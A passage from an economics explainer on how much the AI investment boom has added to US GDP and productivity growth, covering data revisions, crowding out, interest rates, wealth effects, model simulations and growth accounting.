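Furman's 92% came from a milder case of this problem, and the correct share was about two-thirds. The mismatch tends to grow as relative prices move further from those of the reference year, which BEA (2026) kept at 2017 in September's update.

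BEA's published contributions avoid the problem because BEA weights each component's growth by its share of spending in the two periods it is comparing, and the results add up to total growth. For GDP, they are in the "expanded detail" table of contributions. FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment* (2026) gives computers' contribution to investment growth for every quarter since 1959. Private fixed investment includes housing, so computers' contribution to business investment growth is the published figure divided by business investment's share of the total. If that share is four-fifths, a contribution of 4 percentage points to growth in private fixed investment is a contribution of 5 points to growth in business investment.

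### How the estimates changed

BEA fills gaps in its early data with assumptions. Here are its estimates of annualised real GDP growth for each of the last four quarters at each release.

| | Advance | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | due December 23 | 4.3% |

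The fourth-quarter revisions are from Haver Analytics' *U.S. Q4 2025 Real GDP Growth Revised Slower* (2026) and a chart in Brown's article, and the next release date is from BEA's *Release Schedule*. The latest figure differs from the first by about 0.8 points on average, which is more than either of the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of AI's net contribution for the two quarters they measured (0.14 and 0.73 points).

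AI had little to do with the first revision to GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026. BEA (2026) cut its estimate from 2.0% to 1.6% because new Census data lowered its figure for inventories, mainly in manufacturing and retail, and because consumers had spent less on services than it first estimated.

Revised trade data then raised the estimate of first-quarter GDP growth to 2.1%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis had just finished the yearly revision of its international accounts, which lowered imports of consumer goods, capital goods and transport services. Haver Analytics' *Unusually Large Upward Revision in Third Estimate of U.S. Q1 2026* (2026) reports that import growth was revised from 21.1% to 11.8%, and the drag from net trade from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4. A lower estimate of consumer spending offset much of that gain.

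The Federal Reserve staff's figure for AI's contribution to GDP growth, which subtracts net imports of computers, rose with the estimate of GDP growth. It was 0.63 percentage points when the growth estimate was 1.6%, according to Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, and 0.73 points when the estimate was 2.1%. The most likely reason is lower imports of capital goods. BEA also raised its estimate of business investment growth from 10.1% to 10.6%, but that would add only about 0.07 points to GDP growth even if the whole increase were AI spending.

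The revision raised AI's contribution but lowered its share of growth from 39% to 35%, so it could have supported a headline that AI mattered more or one that it mattered less.

In August, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) left second-quarter growth at 1.5%, as higher consumer spending offset higher imports. It also lowered the estimate of what households had spent in shops on "information processing equipment", a category that could be mistaken for AI investment. A month later, BEA's annual update raised growth to 2.2%, citing investment, consumer spending and government spending. The investment revision could include AI-related lines. Readers can check this for earlier quarters in the spreadsheet of revisions by component, 2021 to 2025, on BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates to the National, Industry, State, and County Statistics*.

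BEA revised AI-related lines for the third quarter. It raised its estimate of business investment growth from 12.7% to 16.1%, which accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.9 points it added to GDP growth. Chinn (2026) points out in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that BEA also raised its estimate of growth in the sum of consumer spending and fixed investment by 0.9 points, so the revision to GDP growth didn't come from inventories or trade.

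Lower estimates of inflation accounted for 0.3 points of the upward revision to real GDP growth in BEA's second estimate. The other 0.6 points came from growth in current-dollar GDP, which BEA revised from 5.6% to 6.2%. Consumer price inflation stayed at 2.1%, so the lower prices must have been on investment goods or government purchases. That fits the IANS report that revised producer prices raised software investment. In that part of the revision, BEA estimated that the same spending had bought more software.

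Income data support the higher figure, since gross domestic income grew 4.4% in the quarter.

### Quoting a figure with its vintage

A figure's vintage is the release it came from. Anyone quoting a growth rate should give the quarter, the release and its date, and say whether the rate is real or nominal. For example, real GDP grew at a 4.3% annualised rate in the third quarter, according to BEA's second estimate, published on November 25, 2026.

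When calculating a share of growth, the contribution and the growth rate should come from the same data vintage. Dividing the Federal Reserve staff's 0.73 points by September's 2.5% growth estimate instead of June's 2.1% gives 29%, but the update may have changed the 0.73 too. Revisions affect the share more when growth is low. The staff's 0.14 points for the last quarter of 2025 would be 10% of growth on BEA's advance estimate, 28% on its third and 70% on the latest, without any change in AI spending.

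BEA warns that the table links in its releases show the newest data once the next release is out. It keeps the original figures in its Data Archive.

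## Asking what would have happened without the boom

A contribution to growth can't show what would have happened if the boom hadn't occurred, even when every number in it comes from the same release. Without the boom, other customers would have used some of the same builders, loans and electricity, so the accounting figure overstates what the boom caused. But households would also have owned less valuable shares, and some workers would have earned less, which biases the figure in the opposite direction.

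### What the data centres may have displaced

Crowding out happens when one kind of spending takes workers, materials or loans that other buyers would have used. Investment outside AI has been weak. Knightley finds that business investment other than computers and software fell year on year in every quarter from the last quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026. Furman calculates that private investment excluding computers, communication equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for building costs, nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell 13%, and factory construction fell 22%.

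Data-centre spending now exceeds its old trend by 1.3% of GDP, and the drop of 0.7% of GDP is about half of that. If the boom caused the whole drop, it displaced about half as much investment as it added. That is close to Furman's rough guess, quoted in Fortune (2025), that without the boom, growth elsewhere might have made up about half of its effect.

The timing doesn't fit so well with the idea that the boom pushed down other business investment. When the six-quarter slump began, in late 2024, companies were spending only about $14 billion a year more on computers than the 2015–2022 trend. The Federal Reserve economists, using simulations of building projects, estimated all data-centre investment at about $60 billion that quarter, or 0.2% of GDP. Neither amount could have reduced the $2.8 trillion of other business investment by much.

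Several other things were happening at the time:

- The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act gave $52.7 billion to semiconductor manufacturing and research. Knightley attributes the recent fall in construction for technology other than data centres to the end of that programme, which probably explains much of the fall in factories.
- The Federal Reserve had already raised interest rates to fight inflation, which hits housing and other construction hardest.
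- Tariffs made imported equipment and materials more expensive and harder to plan for.
- Baker mentions that deportations have removed construction workers, so not all of the labour shortage comes from data centres.

The case for crowding out is stronger for 2026, when the boom was much larger. Gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on non-tech projects, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), so contractors have good reason to switch to data centres. Baker notes widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics finds that building costs in the main data-centre markets have been rising about twice as fast as the national average. This comparison is better evidence than any national total, because high interest rates and tariffs affect the whole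 country.

Computer chips are another shared input. New York Fed economists conclude that AI demand has raised chip prices over the past two years and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying some of the cost (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). A carmaker that pays more for memory chips has less to spend on new machines, though nobody seems to have measured how much this has reduced investment.

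*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses a shift-share design, which predicts where data centres would grow based on each area's earlier conditions. This helps separate the effect of a data centre from the reasons for choosing its site. The paper found that data centres raised local employment, construction and house prices, while electricity prices rose only later. The local job gains can't be added up to get a national figure, because some of the workers would have had jobs elsewhere.

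The strongest evidence against crowding out comes from comparing countries. In *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) find that business investment has grown faster in countries better prepared for AI. Total investment was also higher in those countries, so they infer that the gains didn't displace investment in housing or public projects. But their index of AI preparedness measures conditions such as skills and infrastructure in 2023, not AI spending, and well-prepared countries might have invested more anyway. The comparison also can't detect effects that spread across borders, such as higher chip prices.

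### Whether AI raised interest rates

Much of the disagreement about crowding out is about interest rates. Goldman's economists estimated in August that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the interest rate the US government pays to borrow for ten years, rose by about one percentage point in the year to October. Baker reports that most people blame AI for most of the rise, though he isn't sure he agrees.

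If AI caused half a point of the rise, and investment responds in proportion to Goldman's estimate, the loss would be about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. If AI caused only 0.05 points, the loss would be too small to matter.

Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that the effect is large. Since the start of 2023, investment in information processing equipment and software has risen as a share of GDP while all other investment has fallen. Krugman argues that AI demand for loans is the main reason for the fall, and that high interest rates deter investment in data centres less than in houses. Interest is a large part of the cost of owning a building that lasts decades, but a small part for chips, which lose their value within a few years.

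Krugman compared this boom with the one in the 1990s, when non-tech investment rose alongside tech investment because money from abroad financed much of the boom. He sees no similar inflow now. Furman's trade figures partly support this, since the deficit in AI goods has surged while the rest of the deficit has shrunk. But according to Baker, the total trade deficit was close to its record in the third quarter of 2026. A larger trade deficit means more money is coming in from abroad, so the contrast with the 1990s may be fading.

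AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The 2025 total was about 8% of the bonds that non-financial companies issued. *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury* (Ma, 2026) reports the argument that investors who buy these bonds buy fewer Treasuries, so the government has to offer higher yields.

Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, attributes higher yields to the budget deficit rather than AI investment. In the technology bubble around 2000, American non-financial companies as a group went from saving more than they invested to borrowing. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government borrowed heavily. Consistent with this, Alisdair McKay of the Minneapolis Fed points out that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since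 2018 (Horwich, 2026, *How is AI influencing interest rates?*). If total investment hasn't risen as a share of GDP, neither has the private sector's total demand for funds.

Brooks's data end in the first quarter, however, and mortgage rates have risen since. They rose by more than a point over the year to October, mostly in the last two months, according to Baker. Because the rise came so late, it can't explain most of the fall in housing construction, which had already declined in about five of the six quarters before the third quarter of 2026.

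The asset manager PIMCO looked at how bond markets reacted to major AI news, such as the release of a new model, and found that long-term yields tended to fall. This is evidence that investors don't expect AI to raise interest rates permanently. It is weaker evidence about whether companies' borrowing raises rates, because companies don't sell their bonds on the day a model comes out.

Baker's alternative is that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher for longer, but AI could be part of the reason they expect this. *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (Sen, 2026) quotes New York Fed President John Williams and Vice Chair Philip Jefferson saying this autumn that AI demand was pushing up prices. If that's why investors expect higher rates, AI raised yields without any shortage of loans.

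Tariffs probably raised interest rates about as much as AI did. Furman's *What If?* uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the Fed's policy rate would have been about 0.4 percentage points lower by mid-2026 without the 2025–26 tariffs. The AI boom and its stock-market gains together raised the rate by about 0.35 points.

### Household wealth and workers' pay

Share prices have risen enormously since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and richer households spend more. None of this spending appears in a list of AI investment categories. Knightley estimates it as follows:

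1. Households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, a gain of $33 trillion.
2. Households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, so $33 trillion × 0.015 = $495 billion, which rounds to $500 billion.
3. Over the 14 quarters since late 2022, that is about $36 billion a quarter, or $144 billion at an annual rate.
4. This equals 0.65% of consumer spending and 0.44% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026.

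The arithmetic is right, but the third step treats the 1.5 cents as spent only once. Economists usually mean 1.5 cents per year, so someone who becomes $100,000 richer spends an extra $1,500 every year. On that reading, households would have been spending an extra $495 billion a year by mid-2026 because of their gains, about 1.5% of GDP.

To reach that level in three and a half years, the extra spending had to grow by about $141 billion a year, which is again 0.43% or 0.44% of GDP. So 0.44 is a fair estimate of what the gains added to annual growth, given Knightley's assumptions, but it understates how much current spending depends on them by a factor of more than three.

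Knightley got the 1.5 cents by adjusting estimates from a 2025 Federal Reserve paper. In that paper, the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar and everyone else spends 7.5 cents. The top fifth hold 72% of all wealth, so the average weighted by wealth is about 2.7 cents. The average would be 1.5 cents if the top fifth received about 90% of the gains. That's plausible for shares, because the richest tenth of households own almost 90% of them, according to Horwich.

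Other economists use higher numbers. McKay uses about 3 cents for stock wealth, and Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives 4 cents.

The weakest assumption is that AI caused the whole $33 trillion. Financial assets include bank deposits and bonds as well as shares, and they grow when people save. Share prices would probably have risen somewhat without AI too. Furman finds that seven companies in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. As a rough alternative, the table attributes that share of the $33 trillion to AI, using the GDP of $32.7 trillion implied by Knightley's figures.

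| Wealth credited to AI | Cents spent per dollar, each year | Points added to annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| $33 trillion | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| $33 trillion | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| $13 trillion | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| $13 trillion | 2.7 | 0.31 |

Published estimates for 2025 vary just as much. In a Banque de France study, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimate that rising wealth produced about half of the 2.1% growth in US consumption. They relate consumption to income, government transfers, credit, unemployment and share prices, using data from 1990 to 2019, and allow the effect of wealth to differ between rich and other households. Econbrowser equates a one-point change in consumption growth with about two-thirds of a point of GDP growth. But INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, estimates that AI-related wealth effects added only 0.1 points to growth.

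Part of the gap exists because Bigot and Espic count all gains in wealth, whatever caused them. Their model also assumes that households still respond to wealth as they did before 2020, although the rich now own a larger share of it.

Something other than wages seems to be supporting recent consumer spending. According to Baker, spending grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter of 2026, while companies' total wages rose only 0.6% over the year after inflation. Baker thinks richer households are spending stock gains, but people are also drawing on their savings. Goldman's economists, cited by Lichtenberg, add that fiscal stimulus helped earlier in the year.

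The other omitted channel is what data-centre workers spend out of their pay. The total effect on GDP of each dollar of initial spending, called the multiplier, depends on whether the workers would otherwise have been unemployed. With unemployment low, most would have had other work, perhaps for less money. This channel therefore probably adds only a little to GDP, except in places with a lot of new construction.

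Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) points out that if investment and imports have about the same multiplier, their knock-on effects roughly cancel out, as their direct contributions do.

### Taxes, tariffs and the decision to buy

Tax policy may be one cause of the AI boom. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, and Krugman argues that such rules in effect make taxpayers subsidise data centres.

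Deducting the full cost of a $100 server immediately saves a company $21 at the 21% federal tax rate. Spreading the deductions over the usual schedule saves the same total, but the later savings are worth only about $18.70 today if the company discounts future money at 7% a year. The subsidy from immediate deduction is therefore about 2.3% of the server's cost. The actual change was smaller because companies could already deduct part of the cost immediately.

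A discount of that size can't explain much of a 72% rise in real computer investment. The same rule covers machine tools and farm machinery, and spending on those hardly grew. Tax rules may still have helped a little by leaving hyperscalers more cash for further orders, and they help explain why the boom continued despite higher interest rates.

Tariffs affected the timing of companies' purchases more than the amount. Investment in computers rose in each of the three quarters after the import rush of early 2025, whereas it should have fallen if companies had only been buying early. The rush might still distort a growth rate that compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but it can't explain a boom that has lasted this long.

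### Removing the boom from a model

Furman simulated the economy without the boom using FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. It has 284 equations for households, companies, government, trade and financial markets. The simulation first adjusts every equation so that the model reproduces the actual data exactly. It then changes one input and solves the model again, keeping all other shocks to the economy the same. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran the simulations under Furman's direction.

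Furman changes one input to the model, data-centre spending above its 2015–2022 trend, starting in mid-2024. In the model, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates when output and inflation rise.

In this model, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage points by the third quarter of 2026. The domestic part of the above-trend spending was also about 0.3% of GDP (a quarter of the 1.3% total), so the extra spending by workers and the investment lost to higher interest rates roughly offset each other. With the stock-market gains included, GDP is 0.6% higher and unemployment is 0.3 points lower.

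These are effects on the level of GDP after about nine quarters. Spread evenly, the buildout alone adds about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. Including the stock gains raises that to 0.27 points, or roughly an eighth of growth. If data-centre spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP it should reach by the end of 2026, the buildout's effect levels off at about 0.45% of GDP.

Furman warns that FRB/US tends to show small responses, partly because it was estimated on data from calmer times, and that it handles supply chains and financial markets poorly. The simulation also leaves out software and any productivity gains. Its results are more likely too low than too high.

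Oxford Economics' estimate is much larger. Its economist Michael Pearce attributes about a third of US growth to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*, which summarises an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The report traces this contribution to technology companies' spending, data-centre construction with its hiring and tax revenue, and the stock-market rally. Oxford Economics' *AI and the US economy* (February 2025) had called AI's net effect on GDP minimal, at about $50 billion. The forecasting firm Capital Economics also attributes a third of the past year's growth to AI.

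Knightley's one-third share covers only investment less imports, so it isn't the same result, though it sounds similar. Adding the 0.44 percentage points from wealth would raise it to more than half of the 2.3% growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

In *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026), University of Hawaiʻi economist Byron Gangnes estimates that growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower without AI investment and the related stock gains. The economy would probably still not have been in recession. Gangnes puts the extra consumer spending since late 2022 at $255 billion to $509 billion.

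| Estimate | What it covers | Points of annual GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, buildout only | Data centres and their equipment | about 0.13 |
| Furman, with stock gains | The same, plus household wealth | about 0.27 |
| Oxford Economics | Investment, construction and wealth | about 0.75 |
| Gangnes | Investment and wealth | 0.5 to just over 1 |

The Oxford figure is a third of 2.3% growth, or about 0.8 percentage points. Software probably explains some of the gap between the estimates, since Gangnes counts it and Furman doesn't. The rest depends largely on how much other activity would have replaced AI investment. JPMorgan's Michael Feroli raises this objection in the PYMNTS article, saying that nobody can remove AI and leave everything else unchanged. FRB/US is the only one of these approaches that explicitly lets interest rates and other spending adjust, so it is the best guide to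 the direction of the correction, if not its size.

Two other models from 2026 deal with expectations, but neither can establish how much of recent growth AI caused. In the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan simulate households and companies that learn productivity will be much higher a year from now. Spending rises immediately, so output, inflation and interest rates all rise before productivity does. McKay and a colleague, Cristina Arellano, doubt that many households plan this way, and think optimism about AI affects spending mainly through share prices.

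In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI companies' investment plans through 2027 are justified only if the companies expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. As Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* explains, the model treats the US as open to foreign capital, so the return that investors require doesn't rise as companies invest more. Under that assumption, AI investment can't crowd out other investment by raising interest rates.

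## Judging whether the investment raises productivity

A spending boom adds to growth only while the spending is rising. For the boom to lead to lasting growth, the equipment has to raise productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work.

Investment in AI data centres can raise productivity in two ways. It can give workers more machines to use, which economists call capital deepening. It can also help companies get more out of the same workers and machines, which raises total factor productivity (TFP). A hospital might, for example, use AI to do its billing in half the hours. The gains from capital deepening fade unless companies keep buying servers, which wear out or become obsolete within years, while a better way of running a billing office can last much longer.

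### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits output growth into these sources:

output growth = labour's share × growth in labour input + capital's share × growth in capital input + TFP growth

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital. Labour input covers both the hours people work and their skills. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides gives labour productivity, or output per hour:

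growth in output per hour = capital's share × growth in capital per hour + contribution of workers' skills + TFP growth

TFP is whatever remains after the other items, so it includes new technology, better management, and any errors in measuring the rest.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes this breakdown for private businesses outside farming. The figures below, from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), are average annual growth in output per hour and the percentage points each source contributed.

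| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Capital deepening | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Information processing equipment alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | not available |
| Workers' skills | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

In 2025, capital per hour grew 2.3% and contributed 0.9 points to productivity growth, which implies that capital's share of income was about 40%. Productivity growth slowed that year and TFP growth fell by almost half, even though real investment in computers rose 72%.

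BLS's 2025 figures are preliminary. It normally tracks 90 types of asset, but for the latest year it uses only six, which puts servers and tractors in the same category. A server has to earn back its price within a few years, so a dollar spent on servers provides more capital services each year than a dollar spent on tractors. The preliminary figures therefore probably understate capital deepening in 2025 and overstate TFP.

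### What the extra computers add

Because detailed capital data for the boom years are lacking, this rough calculation estimates the contribution of the extra computers from investment in computers above its 2015–2022 trend.

1. In the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, companies bought about $168 billion more computers than the trend implied.
2. Suppose computers lose 30% of their value each year. After subtracting that loss on the new machines, and on about $35 billion of extra machines bought earlier, the extra stock grew by about $136 billion.
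3. To break even, each dollar of computers then has to earn about 40 cents a year, made up of 30 cents for lost value and 10 cents for investors. The additional stock should therefore produce about $54 billion a year.
4. Private businesses outside farming produce roughly three-quarters of GDP, or about $24.5 trillion. Dividing $54 billion by that gives 0.22%.

Hours worked barely grew over the period, so nearly all of this is an increase in output per hour. Assuming that computers lose value faster or slower does not change the answer much.

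| Value lost each year | Growth in extra stock | Extra output a year | Added to productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $147 billion | $44 billion | 0.18 points |
| 30% | $136 billion | $54 billion | 0.22 points |
| 40% | $126 billion | $63 billion | 0.26 points |

The extra computers probably added about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth, roughly a tenth of the total. Ordinary equipment purchases were adding about 0.1 points before the boom, so the combined figure is perhaps 0.3, compared with 0.5 in the 1990s.

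The third step assumes that the machines earn enough to justify their cost, which is what many readers will want to know. BLS's method makes a similar assumption because it weights each asset by the income it is assumed to earn. If half the new servers sat idle, growth accounting would still attribute most of this contribution to them, and the waste would appear as lower TFP. So a rise in capital deepening is not evidence that the investment paid off.

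The gain would also shrink if the boom ended. The extra stock was worth about $171 billion by mid-2026. If spending returned to its trend, that stock would lose about $51 billion in value in the first year, taking about 0.08 percentage points off productivity growth.

### Output per hour in 2026

BLS first estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. It raised the figure to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) after BEA revised GDP upwards. Over the quarter alone, output per hour grew at a 4.9% annualised rate, the fastest since 2020, with output growing at 4.9% and hours unchanged.

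One quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence because the figures are volatile and subject to revision. In June, BLS cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026). The average since the end of 2019, 2.3% a year, is more informative. It looks like a revival compared with the 1.5% average of the previous business cycle, but it is about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

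Productivity in non-financial corporations rose much faster, by 5.0% over the year. This gain may be real, but the accounts measure these companies' output from their income, so some of it may reflect Nvidia's profits on chips made and sold abroad instead of more efficient work at other companies.

Companies can also raise output per hour for a while by working people and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that tries to remove this effect. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that this measure grew only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) cites Federal Reserve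 research that attributes much of the recent gain to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

In a May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed President Alberto Musalem (2026) cited a staff estimate of a 25% probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter. The strong third quarter would presumably raise that probability, though probably not to near certainty.

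### Comparing industries

National productivity figures combine any effect of AI with everything else that happened after the pandemic. If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it more should show faster productivity growth than the others.

Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could do. Information, finance, and professional and business services are in the high group, while construction, utilities, transport and hospitality are in the low one. Productivity has grown faster in the high group, but the gap between the groups has hardly changed. They suggest that a widening gap would be early evidence of an AI effect, though productivity in the high group might have followed a different trend even without AI.

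Other studies seem to disagree with this, and with each other. BEA (2026) and BLS jointly publish accounts that apply growth accounting to 63 industries from 1997 to 2024. Nine of the 11 industries that use AI most had faster TFP growth than the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, compares productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of firms in each industry that use AI. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where that share was 10 percentage points higher. But when CSIS tested six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, none predicted where productivity sped up.

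The results can be reconciled because BEA and the Kansas City Fed looked at which industries had fast productivity growth, while CSIS looked at which industries' growth had accelerated. Productivity at software companies and data processors was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, and these companies also adopted AI early, so AI use and fast growth would be correlated even if AI had not yet raised productivity. BEA says its comparison doesn't show that AI caused the gains. Acceleration is the better test of whether a boom that began in 2023 has raised productivity.

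Çakır Melek and Miller also came closer to that test by comparing each industry's AI use with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth since the 2010s. They found almost no relationship, with AI use accounting for about 3% of the variation between industries. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information industry's, though fewer manufacturers use AI.

The productivity gains were also narrow. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries from the lowest contributor to the highest and added up their contributions. The total stayed below zero until they had included 64% of the economy. The pickup could be fragile or at an early stage, since new technologies often help a few industries first.

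All of this evidence is old for a fast-moving subject. The industry accounts end in 2024, when spending on computers had only just risen above its trend. They show computer hardware contributing less in 2021–2024 (0.04 points a year) than in 1997–2021 (0.13), so they are little help in judging whether the later investment is raising productivity. They do rule out an AI effect large enough to have changed whole industries by 2024.

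### Acemoglu's small estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The calculation multiplies the share of work that AI will do by how much cheaper AI makes it:

- AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the economy.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
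- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%, or total costs by about 14.4%.

TFP gain = 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Acemoglu then lowers the result to about 0.53%, because the early experiments studied easy-to-learn tasks and AI should help less with harder ones. On this reasoning, Acemoglu writes, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted by the Richmond Fed).

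The multiplication is hard to dispute, but the inputs are open to argument because they come from studies of early systems, and AI has improved a great deal since. Soto and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. If all three inputs were twice as large, the gain would be eight times as large, about 5.3% over ten years or 0.5 percentage points a year. The approach also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

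Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of the effect of early AI tools if companies used them only to cut costs on existing work. It is still not far below the mainstream. According to the Canadian bank BMO, most private forecasters expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Anthropic, which sells AI, estimates 1.0 to 1.2 points.

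### Gains that arrive late

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that statistics understate the gains from a major new technology at first and may overstate them later, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. To use a technology like AI, companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and rewrite software, and much of that effort creates assets the national accounts don't count.

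Imagine a company with 100 workers who each produce one unit of output. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% during the redesign, although the five workers are building something valuable. Afterwards it rises by almost 16% in one step. Part of that rise is the return on the redesign, but growth accounting attributes the whole rise to TFP because nobody counted the redesign as an asset.

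Soto and colleagues add other reasons why experiments can find large gains that don't show up nationally. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make a company 10% more productive if the code then waits for testing. Surveys also suggest that most firms that use AI use it only lightly. Musalem adds that when one industry becomes more efficient and its prices fall, workers often move to industries where productivity grows slowly.

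The J-curve is a plausible account of how earlier technologies spread, but it is hard to test before the gains arrive, because weak productivity figures could mean that the gains are late or that there won't be any. The theory also doesn't explain the current figures very well, since measured productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s instead of dipping. Its supporters could say that the dip has ended or that other improvements are hiding it. Better evidence for the theory would be TFP growth that picks up first in the companies that reorganised earliest.

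### The case that AI is already in the figures

Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) estimates that productivity grew about 2% a year over the previous five years, up from 1.5% before the pandemic. Technology and related industries, such as scientific research and consulting, account for 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of the acceleration. Output in the technology industry kept growing very fast while hiring slowed sharply. Goldman thinks this is at least partly due to AI, but says it is too early to credit AI with all of it.

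Productivity in the information industry has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though AI's effect on productivity isn't clear in national data.

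The timing is a problem for this view, because Goldman's period includes 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. Philip Luck, who wrote the CSIS analysis, suggests one such cause, which is that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then hired slowly while output caught up. Industries that had kept the most extra workers later slowed their growth in hours the most, even after Luck controlled for exposure to AI.

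Luck's explanation fits 2023 and 2024 well, but it gets weaker with time because companies can only use up their spare workers once. Hours worked rose just 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, more than four years after companies hoarded workers, while output rose 2.6%. Spare workers seem unlikely to explain much of that. Lower immigration, years of investment in automation, and AI are better explanations, but the available data can't separate their effects.

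### The 1990s comparison

Optimists often point to the 1990s, when productivity rose after investment did. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, recalls in the bank's *The AI Moment* that businesses in the mid-1990s were spending more and more on computers and software with little effect on official productivity figures.

According to the BLS table, businesses' stock of computers grew 28.6% a year in the 1990s and only half as fast from 2000 to 2007, after the technology bubble burst. But productivity growth rose from 2.2% to 2.7% a year between those periods, and TFP growth rose from 0.9% to 1.3%, as companies were still learning to use what they had bought. Even these gains lasted only about a decade, with TFP growth falling to 0.6% a year between 2007 and 2019.

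Luck notes that output grew about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, well above its usual 3%, and that hours rose too. Output growth is now closer to normal, and hours are almost flat.

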